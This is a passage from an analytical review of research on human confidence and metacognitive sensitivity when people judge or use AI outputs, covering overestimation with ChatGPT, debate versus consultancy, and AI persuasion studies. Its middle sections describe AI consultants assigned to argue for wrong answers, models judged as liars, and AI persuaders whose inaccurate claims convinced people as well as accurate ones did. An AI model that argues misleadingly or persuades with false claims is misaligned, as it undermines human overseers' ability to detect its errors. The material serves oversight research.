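| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence when right | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Average AUROC2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT clearly helped participants, since 3,543 people in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. But participants with ChatGPT scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

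Participants' estimates of their total scores measure bias. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by the "four points" that Fernandes and colleagues report. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the overestimation, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. The confidence ratings suggest less overconfidence with ChatGPT. When the ratings are read as probabilities, average confidence was about 18 percentage points above accuracy for people with ChatGPT in Study 2, and about 27 points above it for those without.

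A person who estimates 17 and scores 13 may or may not know which seven answers are wrong. This sensitivity can be measured only from the ratings for individual problems. In all three groups, these ratings were only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues consider an AUROC2 of 0.62 very low and take it as a sign that people monitor themselves poorly when they use AI, but the people without AI had almost the same value.

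Individual AUROC2 scores mean very little. In Study 1, 36 people scored 0.5 or below, and Fernandes and colleagues describe these participants' confidence as effectively random or worse. But with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, the standard error of one person's AUROC2 is about 0.13. The standard deviation across participants was 0.11, so chance could account for all the differences between them, including the 36 low scores.

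### Knowledge of AI

Participants with ChatGPT also completed a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, although they scored no better. The correlation between claimed technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, so claimed understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. Claimed skill at using AI in practice had no significant link with overestimation in either study, and claimed skill at appraising AI critically had a weak link only in Study 2.

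People rated their own knowledge, so the result may simply reflect a tendency among some people to rate themselves highly, both on their understanding of AI and on their test score. Only an objective test of AI knowledge could show that knowledge itself goes with poorer self-assessment. The link with sensitivity is even less clear. People who claimed more technical understanding had a significantly lower AUROC2 in Study 2 (a correlation of −0.21) but not in Study 1 (−0.10).

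The paper reports that some participants estimated their scores very accurately, but Aalto University's summary of it for general readers, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, states that participants "all overestimated" their performance.

### A model of the estimates

Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a computational model to see whether weaker performers overestimated themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The model gives each person a level of skill, θ, and predicts two numbers:

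expected score = 20 × Φ(θ)

expected estimate = 20 × Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here *b* is a bias shared by the whole group, and a positive value means people overestimate themselves. Each group also has a single value of σ, which determines how steeply people's estimates rise with their skill. When σ is 1, the estimates rise about as steeply as the scores do. When it is larger, the estimates bunch together near the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones. The researchers call σ metacognitive noise, but in models such as Guggenmos's that term means random error in individual confidence ratings.

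In Study 1, the typical values were 0.45 for *b* and 1.01 for σ with ChatGPT, against 0.23 and 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' participants. In Study 2, they were 0.63 and 1.13 with ChatGPT, and 0.75 and 1.53 without AI. The formulas turn these into the following estimates:

| Expected score | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Jansen and colleagues, without AI | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
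|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 15 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

People with ChatGPT had about twice the bias of Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI. Strong performers with ChatGPT overestimated themselves, while those without AI underestimated themselves. But the two groups came from different studies. When Fernandes and colleagues collected the data for both groups, the predicted estimates differed by a point or less, and the bias was, if anything, smaller with ChatGPT.

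They conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears with AI, because σ was close to 1 in both groups that used it. They also note that σ could be close to 1 because ChatGPT made everyone about equally skilled. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. This suggests that ChatGPT gave most people the same wrong answers to the same few problems. About three-quarters of the 11,944 prompts were largely copies of the problem text, and 145 participants described relying heavily on the AI. If people differ mainly in how faithfully they copied, their scores are a poor measure of their own reasoning, and there is little skill for their estimates to track.

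### Confidence after taking advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested whether advice from an AI changes people's confidence in themselves. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before and after each task, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI from 1 to 7. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice written by GPT-4. Those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Afterwards, people who had taken advice were more confident in the AI, while those who had declined it were more confident in themselves.

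In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, because people who choose to take advice may differ in other ways from those who don't. Receiving advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. This is better evidence that AI affects self-confidence than a comparison between separate studies would be.

The researchers had also removed an important step from every plan the AI offered. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the advice thoroughly, so they missed key information. Their greater confidence may have been partly justified by the added detail and partly mistaken because of the omission. The ratings can't separate the two, because they apply to whole plans, which have no simple right or wrong answer. Researchers also couldn't calculate d′ for spotting the missing step, because there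 were no complete AI plans for comparison.

### When accuracy is borrowed

People in these experiments often adopted the AI's answer. When someone does this, their estimate of whether the AI is right is also their confidence in their own answer. The rating is then a type 2 judgement, whereas in Steyvers and colleagues' study it was a type 1 judgement. Their confidence may also be based only on their own evidence, even though their answer uses the AI's.

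Suppose a judge reviews equal numbers of correct and flawed outputs. Working alone, she has a d′ of 1 and is right 69% of the time. She then gets an AI tool that labels each output "correct" or "flawed" with 90% accuracy on both kinds. If she adopts every label, her hit rate is 0.90 and her false alarm rate is 0.10, so her measured d′ is 2.56.

She still needs some way to decide which labels to trust, and all she has is her own evidence. Suppose the tool's errors are unrelated to that evidence, and she is more confident the more strongly it supports the label. When a label is right, her evidence favours it by half a standard deviation on average. When a label is wrong, her evidence goes against it by the same amount. The distance between the two averages, *d*, is therefore 1. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give the formula that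 converts this distance into AUROC2:

AUROC2 = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

The table compares the judge's results with and without the tool. The meta-d′ in the second row is based on her giving a high rating whenever her own evidence favours the label. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.56 would have an AUROC2 of 0.86.

| How she decides and rates her confidence | Accuracy | d′ | AUROC2 | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
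|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, using her own evidence for both | 69% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adopts the label, and is more confident when her evidence supports it | 90% | 2.56 | 0.76 | 1.66 | 0.65 |
| Adopts the label, and is more confident when the output seems clear-cut to her either way | 90% | 2.56 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, her M-ratio is about a third lower, although she reads her own evidence as well as before. But her confidence is more useful, since her AUROC2 has risen from 0.66 to 0.76. When she worked alone, the evidence that led her into an error also made her confident in it. Now she uses her evidence to check a verdict that someone else reached.

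She is also right to defer to the tool. Each label has nine-to-one odds of being correct, and her own evidence outweighs those odds on fewer than 1% of outputs. If she overruled the tool only in those cases, her accuracy would rise from 90.0% to 90.1%. So a judge who makes nearly the best possible decisions, and has perfect access to her own evidence, can still have an M-ratio of about 0.65. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.56 would know how strong the evidence was for each verdict, but this judge gets only a label from the tool. If the tool gave an informative confidence rating, she could use that too. In the behavioural experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, people made better decisions when the AI's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

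In the last row of the table, the judge becomes more confident when an output seems clearly flawed but the tool has labelled it "correct". She should doubt the label instead. This is a failure, but not necessarily one of introspection, because she may be accurately reporting how clear each output seemed to her.

Real AI errors are probably related to the judge's evidence, because some outputs mislead both people and AI. If her evidence favoured neither answer on the outputs that the AI got wrong, her AUROC2 would be about 0.64 instead of 0.76. A low AUROC2 could therefore mean that the AI's errors are hard for her to spot, rather than that she is poor at knowing when her judgements are right.

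Accuracy gained by copying ChatGPT's answers would explain the results of Fernandes and colleagues' Study 2 quite well. People with ChatGPT got 67% of the problems right, and people without AI got 49%. An ideal observer's AUROC2 would be higher in the more accurate group, so the two groups' nearly equal values of 0.62 and 0.61 suggest lower metacognitive efficiency with AI. But if most of the extra accuracy came from copied answers, people's insight into their own reasoning could have been the same in both groups.

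### Measuring the judge apart from the AI

One way round this problem is to measure people's M-ratio on a task without AI, then observe how they work with AI. Chiu (2026) did this with 65 people in *The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Chiu divided them into a high and a low group by their M-ratios on a dot-judging task. They then worked with an AI on a Chinese version of Connections, a puzzle in which players sort words into related groups. The AI expressed its confidence and doubts to only some of the participants.

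The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people with a high M-ratio more often questioned the AI's suggestions, explored alternatives and rejected groupings that it had proposed. People with a low M-ratio were more affected by the kind of AI they worked with. When it expressed no doubts, they were more likely to ask it for specific words or let it take the lead.

We would expect this behaviour if metacognitive efficiency helps people supervise an AI, but the evidence is weak. With about 32 people in each group, the study would usually miss a difference in accuracy smaller than about half a standard deviation. Chiu also examined many aspects of the conversations, so some differences could have arisen by chance. The grouping is uncertain too. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio's test–retest correlation was only 0.42 with 400 decisions per person. At that level, about 36% of people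 split into two groups at the median would change groups when tested on another day. Chiu's thesis also lists as a limitation that insight into judgements of dots may not carry over to judgements about words.

Li and Steyvers offer firmer evidence that a person's metacognitive sensitivity matters when an AI is involved, although their participants never worked with one. They used an existing dataset in which 145 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They paired each person's answers with those of 20 image classifiers. For each picture, a rule chose the person's answer or the classifier's, whichever was more likely to be right given how accurate each had been at that level of confidence. The combined answers tended to be more accurate when the person had higher metacognitive sensitivity, and the accuracy predicted by Li and Steyvers'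 equations correlated at 0.92 with the observed accuracy.

Their equations show how much a reviewer's sensitivity can matter. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and its confidence never varies. One reviewer is also right 75% of the time, with an AUROC2 of 0.60, while another is right only 70% of the time but has an AUROC2 of 0.76. Combined with the AI by this rule, the first reviewer reaches 77.7% accuracy and the second 80.4%. The less accurate reviewer gets the better combined result because her ratings show more clearly when to use her answer rather than the AI's. The sensitivity of the AI's ratings matters for the same reason, and Servajean and Servajean recommend assessing it with meta-d′ where the task allows it.

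The rule works only if the reviewer commits to her answer before she sees the AI's. Researchers could use the same order to solve the problem of borrowed accuracy. They could calculate d′ and meta-d′ from her first verdicts and ratings, which the AI hasn't influenced, and ask for a second verdict and rating after showing her each AI answer. If her M-ratio fell only in the second round, and mainly because her d′ had risen, they would have good reason to attribute the fall to the AI's verdicts rather than to her introspection.

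## Experiments in which an AI argues or persuades

If a judge commits to her own verdict before she sees the AI's, a researcher can measure how much the AI influences her. In the experiments below, the AI usually also argues for its answer, and researchers often told it to argue for the wrong one. None of these studies reports meta-d′ or an M-ratio. But most recorded verdicts and confidence, and the published figures allow rough estimates of d′ in several cases and of meta-d′ in two.

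### Debate and consultancy

Three of the studies compare debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is right about half the time, and the judge must decide whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. It represents a bad case of relying on a single AI adviser, which may sound convincing when it is wrong.

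Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, took turns as experts and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read. Experts could show the judge short, verified quotations. The judge gave each of two answers a probability, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

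*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

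Debate has not always helped. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers at DeepMind got no positive results on general-knowledge and science tests when weaker language models judged the debates.

### Confidence in the two formats

Michael and colleagues measured calibration as Steyvers and colleagues did, by the average gap between stated probability and accuracy. The gap was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with people. With GPT-4 as the expert, it was 0.16 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies. Small samples produce gaps by chance, and there were fewer consultancies than debates, so this is only modest evidence that debate improved calibration.

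In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only slightly better than the 84% for all verdicts. Judges had good reason to be careful, because they lost 4.3 points for a wrong answer at 95% and only one for answering 50%. But in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other.

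Khan and colleagues found the opposite bias, with judges underconfident in debates. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right.

These figures allow a rough estimate of meta-d′. Of every 100 verdicts, 88 were right and 12 wrong. Judges were confident in 65, of which about 61 were right and 4 wrong, so they were confident in 69% of their right verdicts and 33% of their wrong ones. An unbiased judge who is right 88% of the time has a d′ of 2.35. An ideal observer with that d′ who was also confident in 69% of right verdicts would be confident in only 16% of wrong ones. The judges' confidence fits a meta-d′ of about 1.6, which gives an M-ratio of about 0.7.

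Each judge gave a single number that served as both verdict and rating, so the ratio of 0.7 can't mean that evidence was lost between the two, as it would normally suggest. Some debates may have pointed convincingly towards the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of reversed evidence. Judges may also have used the scale differently, and pooling cautious judges with bold ones lowers the ratio. Sampling error alone could also explain the result. If the four formats had equal shares of the 953 test verdicts, these debates produced only about 29 errors, which would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

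Confidence was still useful. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on the same question and weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had views on the subject, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued over three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant. Before and after the arguments, judges gave a verdict of "true" or "false" and a separate confidence rating from 0 to 100.

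Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. The 4.7-point difference was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups in how much debate helped (p = 0.13). The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

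Rahman and colleagues also split the verdicts by how confident judges were at the start. The accuracy figures for "before" in this table follow from the rates at which judges switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

| Confidence before the AI argued | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 49% | 56% | 57% | 77% |
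| Moderate (40–70) | 55% | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Strong (70–100) | 69% | 63% | 70% | 71% |

Before the AI argued, the judges had some idea of when they were right. In the consultancy condition, they were strongly confident in about 59% of their right verdicts and 43% of their wrong ones. If they had no bias towards "true" or "false", their d′ was 0.58 and their meta-d′ about 0.67, so their M-ratio was about 1.15. This ratio is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 2, and differences in difficulty between claims may have inflated it. Still, nothing suggests that these judges used their evidence poorly when they rated their confidence.

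Consultancy reduced this advantage from 15 points to about seven, as strongly confident verdicts became less accurate and the others slightly more accurate. Debate helped most where judges had been unsure, although the low-confidence groups were small.

After the AI had argued, the Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, where lower is better. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate produces better-calibrated confidence. However, about two-thirds of the difference would follow from accuracy alone. A judge who said "85% sure" every time would score 0.23 in debate and 0.30 in consultancy, only because judges were wrong more often in consultancy.

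A judge who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the ratings after a consultancy, if read as probabilities, were worse than no information. The scale may partly explain this. Judges chose between only two verdicts but could rate their confidence in their choice at 20, and they may not have meant that it was probably wrong.

### What a lone persuader changes

In a consultancy, the same AI argues for the right answer in some sessions and a wrong one in others, which makes it a controlled comparison of truthful and misleading arguments. Consultancies also fit signal detection theory, with right and wrong answers as the two classes of item and the judge accepting or rejecting each answer. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

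The table shows this applied to the published results. In the row for judges who had not yet heard the consultant, "accepted" means that their first verdict matched the answer the consultant would later argue for. The 88% rests on the assumption that half of the human consultants had the right answer.

| Judges and consultants | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Criterion *c* |
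|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | +0.24 |
| Rahman and colleagues, before hearing GPT-4o | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Rahman and colleagues, after hearing GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

As a consultant, GPT-4o hardly changed how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. It mainly made them more willing to accept whatever it argued for. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, and their acceptance of right answers by 22. Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains on right answers nearly offset the losses on wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that GPT-4o had no effect.

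Mainstream judges accepted 71% of the wrong answers and sceptics accepted 53%. People who are sceptical about COVID-19 may also be sceptical about an AI's claims, but the study can't separate the two kinds of scepticism.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment two years earlier, GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers, but also 26% of its right ones. When they caught the AI in a clumsy falsehood, they knew its answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could never entirely remove their doubt. Human consultants were better at hiding evidence against their answers. In just over half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant.

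The M-ratio would be poor at detecting the kind of influence that GPT-4o had. An ideal observer whose criterion moved from −0.01 to −0.66 would still have an M-ratio of 1. If the researcher instead sorted the same verdicts into "true" and "false", the ratio would be about 1.1. Average confidence might be more informative. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancies and 9.9% in debates.

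### An AI that is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge an AI that gives its own best answer. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each considered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 36 correctly and 12 incorrectly, which is more realistic for an adviser than being wrong half the time. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. They set a probability slider before seeing its answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of research online. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

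Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, so several hours of checking per person did not improve accuracy.

Over the whole process, participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But their confidence in the wrong answers kept rising while they did the research meant to test those answers. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can be misled on one question, but over many wrong answers, new evidence should on average lower the log-odds she gives them (the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right). Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

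Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Several wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. That is a good reason only if their search would probably have found a contradiction when the AI was wrong. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could therefore follow most of the suggestions carefully, find no error and become more confident in a wrong answer.

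There were only 12 wrong answers, and they may have been unusually hard to refute, so the size of the effect could differ with other questions. An earlier experiment by the same group is weak evidence that hearing both sides helps. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% that the model scored alone. People who also saw its arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. Each participant answered only four questions.

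### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI systems could persuade people in writing better than skilled humans could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, an AI or a human tried to increase a participant's agreement with a policy position, and the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems raised agreement by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

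When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These results show that AI can change people's minds, but policy positions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't classify a change of mind as a hit or a false alarm, and can't calculate d′ or meta-d′ from the results. A person gets the same score whether a good argument or a misleading one changed her mind.

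Hackenburg and colleagues checked the facts that persuaders cited. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. If people can barely tell the two apart, their confidence would be nearly useless for finding the errors, even if their metacognition were ideal. But participants rated the honesty of a whole conversation, and they might do better if they judged one claim at a time, as in Zaman's proposal for scoring subclaims.

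The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely across conditions, and better than the number of accurate claims. Volume may be one reason debate protects judges better than consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each side had up to 150 words per argument, while a consultant had 300 words and no opponent.

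### What a re-analysis could test

The table shows what each study recorded and whether it could support a meta-d′ analysis:

| Study | What judges reported | Verdicts per judge | Use for meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | One probability, updated every round | About 22 over four conditions | Poor: too few verdicts and no separate confidence rating |
| Khan and colleagues | One probability, from 5% to 95% | About 45 in the test, 158 with earlier rounds | Limited: no separate confidence rating |
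| Rahman and colleagues | "True" or "false", then confidence | About 7 consultancies and 9 debates | Suitable for group estimates only |
| Recchia and colleagues | One probability, given three times | 48 | Limited: no separate confidence rating |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, or a donation | None | None: no right answer |

Rahman and colleagues' public data are the most promising. Their judges gave a verdict and a separate confidence rating both before and after the AI argued, which would separate a judge's own insight from the AI's influence. A researcher could calculate AUROC2 at both points for the 448 consultancies. AUROC2 is usually criticised because it rises with performance, but that would matter little here because accuracy was nearly the same before and after. A clear fall in AUROC2 would mean that a persuasive AI can make confidence a worse guide to errors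 even when accuracy barely changes.

With about 180 wrong verdicts at each point, the standard error of each AUROC2 would be around 0.03, so the analysis could detect a fall of about 0.08 but probably not a much smaller one. Comparing consultancy with debate would be harder, because debate's higher accuracy should raise AUROC2 by about 0.08 even if debate doesn't improve judges' insight. A hierarchical fit could correct for that in principle, but seven to nine verdicts per judge is far fewer than the 50 or so needed in Fleming's simulations.

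Recchia and colleagues have also published their data. The slider ratings could be used to test whether each stage changed d′ or the criterion, with GPT-4's right and wrong answers as the two classes. If 20 minutes of research mostly lowered the criterion, it made participants more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 1,272 ratings of wrong answers at each stage all concern the same 12 questions, so the analysis would have to treat both questions and people as sources of chance variation.

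## Experiments on improving judges' metacognitive sensitivity

Most of the experiments so far measured judges' metacognitive sensitivity without trying to improve it. A team that relies on human judges would also like their confidence to better indicate when they are wrong. Two ways to do this are to tell judges how well their confidence has matched their accuracy and to show them an AI's confidence next to its answer.

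### Training with feedback on confidence

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tested feedback on 61 people over ten online sessions. In the first and last sessions, participants decided which of two images was brighter and, in a separate task, which of two images they had seen before. They did each task with words and with abstract shapes, and rated their confidence in every decision from 1 to 4. The eight sessions in between contained 2,160 brightness decisions. After every 27 of these, participants received points. In the control group (32 people), the points depended on how hard a task they could manage. In the other group (29 people), they depended on this score, averaged over the 27 decisions:

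score = 1 − (outcome − p)²

This is one minus the Brier score, where *p* is the probability that the rating stands for, so it reflects both calibration and sensitivity. In all but one of the tasks, the software adjusted the difficulty to keep people's accuracy at about 75%.

By the last session, the score had risen in the group given feedback on confidence and fallen in the control group. The logarithm of the M-ratio also rose in the feedback group (p = 0.015) and did not change significantly in the control group. The two groups' changes differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, as estimated from the test statistics, which would be a useful gain if the training caused it.

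The title's claim that the gain is "domain-general" rests on the score, which improved similarly for the trained brightness task and the untrained memory task. The gain in M-ratio extended to the untrained type of image, but the evidence on whether it extended to memory was inconclusive.

### Was it the training?

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two features of the set-up that could have produced the gain. Participants earned no points in the first session, and expecting a reward can make people more confident regardless of how well they are doing. The meaning of the ratings also changed. In the first session, 1 meant "very low confidence". In a choice between two images, that most naturally means a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. In the training sessions, the scoring rule for the feedback group treated a 1 as certainty of being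 wrong.

The change in meaning gave participants a strong reason to use higher ratings. The table uses the scoring rule to show the average score of someone who is right 75% of the time and always gives the same rating, and who therefore has no metacognitive sensitivity. The last two columns use the scale that Rouy and colleagues adopted for their own experiment.

| Rating always given | Original scale | Average score | Corrected scale | Average score |
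|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

A participant could raise her score on the original scale from 0.64 to 0.81 by pressing 3 every time instead of 2, but no change in her response habits could raise it by more than 0.06 on the corrected scale.

Average confidence rose sharply in the feedback group. Carpenter and colleagues recognised that this could inflate the score, but argued that it couldn't explain the higher M-ratio, because when they artificially raised the ratings from the first session, the score went up and the M-ratio went down. Rouy and colleagues expect raising the ratings to increase the M-ratio instead. They suggest that people can hold two confidence criteria steady more easily than four, and they cite evidence that the criteria for high ratings are noisier,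 so merging the high ratings can raise the M-ratio. Rahnev's recoded data support their view, since the M-ratio was slightly higher in the more confident version.

The timing also counts against a training effect. Carpenter and colleagues described a gradual rise in the M-ratio over the eight sessions. Rouy and colleagues re-analysed the data and confirmed the original results, but found that the feedback group had already gained on the control group by the first training session (p = 0.035). From that session to the last, the change in M-ratio did not differ significantly between the groups, and the data favoured no difference by nearly four to one. The feedback group's average confidence jumped within the first five decisions of the first training session, after participants had read the new instructions and done a few practice trials but before they had received any points for the session's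 decisions.

Rouy and colleagues then ran their own version, with points in every session and the corrected scale throughout. They planned to keep recruiting until the data were five times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. They reached that threshold at their first check, after 18 people, in favour of no improvement in the M-ratio.

The sample is small, and 51 of the 69 people who began the experiment dropped out or were excluded, many because of technical faults. The researchers also used Carpenter and colleagues' control group instead of recruiting their own, so participants were not randomly assigned to treatments. And because they corrected both faults at once, it is unclear which one mattered. Even so, the experiment and the re-analysis together leave little reason to think that eight sessions of feedback raised anyone's metacognitive efficiency. Rouy and colleagues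 call the earlier claims premature rather than refuted, which seems fair.

The failure may have occurred because participants received one total for 27 decisions and couldn't tell which ratings had lost them points. Reviewers of AI outputs could instead learn after each verdict whether it was right and what they had missed. This may not be enough, since Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, report that feedback reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged.

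Even a successful training programme with dots or images might not help people who check legal summaries. Mazancieux and colleagues found that people's metacognitive efficiency was correlated across tasks, and they took this as support for the idea that training in one task could carry over to another. But they also concluded that efficiency depends partly on abilities specific to each task. They cited Carpenter and colleagues' training effect, which Rouy and colleagues had not yet tested.

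### The feedback studies cited for debate judges

The proposal to score judges of AI debates with meta-d′ also suggests giving the judges feedback after each debate, so that their confidence more reliably reflects whether they are right. It cites two works as evidence that this can be done.

In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020), 116 people dragged numbered circles across a screen in order and had to remember to send ten of the 25 circles in each round to a different side. In some rounds they relied on memory, and in others they could set reminders. Before each of nine rounds, half the participants predicted what percentage of the ten special circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their actual percentage and whether they had guessed too high or too low. The other half made no predictions and got no feedback.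 Everyone then estimated their average performance with and without reminders.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, own memory | −0.8 points | −14.6 points |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 18.9 points | 16.3 points |
| Average bias, with reminders | −1.6 points | −5.9 points |

People without feedback underestimated their memory by about 15 points, while those with feedback showed almost no average bias. The debate proposal is therefore right that feedback removed underconfidence, but this is a change in metacognitive bias. Participants estimated their overall performance and never rated their confidence in a single decision, so the data can't be used to calculate meta-d′ or tell whether sensitivity changed.

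The improvement was also smaller for individuals than for the group. Estimates were spread at least as widely with feedback as without it, and the average error with feedback was close to zero because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Combining the average bias with the spread gives a typical error of about 19 points with feedback and 22 without.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions either. In a later stage, participants could choose between earning ten points per circle from memory and earning fewer points with reminders. Both groups chose reminders more often than was worthwhile, and the group with feedback did so slightly more. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people also use reminders to save effort. A debate judge who learns that she is often wrong might likewise keep accepting the first plausible argument to avoid the effort of checking.

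The other work is a 2021 meta-analysis by Gutierrez de Blume, which the debate proposal cites for a "large" effect of about 0.56 standard deviations on metacognitive monitoring. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. More importantly, "monitoring" can refer to calibration as well as sensitivity, so an average effect on monitoring can't be used to estimate how much meta-d′ would rise. These two works support using feedback to correct debate judges' overconfidence or underconfidence, but they don't support expecting a higher M-ratio.

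### Showing judges the AI's confidence

If it is hard to improve people's sense of when they are right, it might be better to work on AIs that signal their likely errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers calculated how much this could help. In their model, a person and an AI each answer a question, and the person decides whose answer to use. The AI's confidence is transformed from a 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one, where it forms one bell curve when the AI is right and another, centred on a lower value, when it is wrong. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d*, which determines the AI's AUROC2.

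The person should use the AI's answer when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely than she is to be right, and her own answer otherwise. If she is right with probability *h* on every question and the AI is right with probability *a*, the accuracy of the final answers is:

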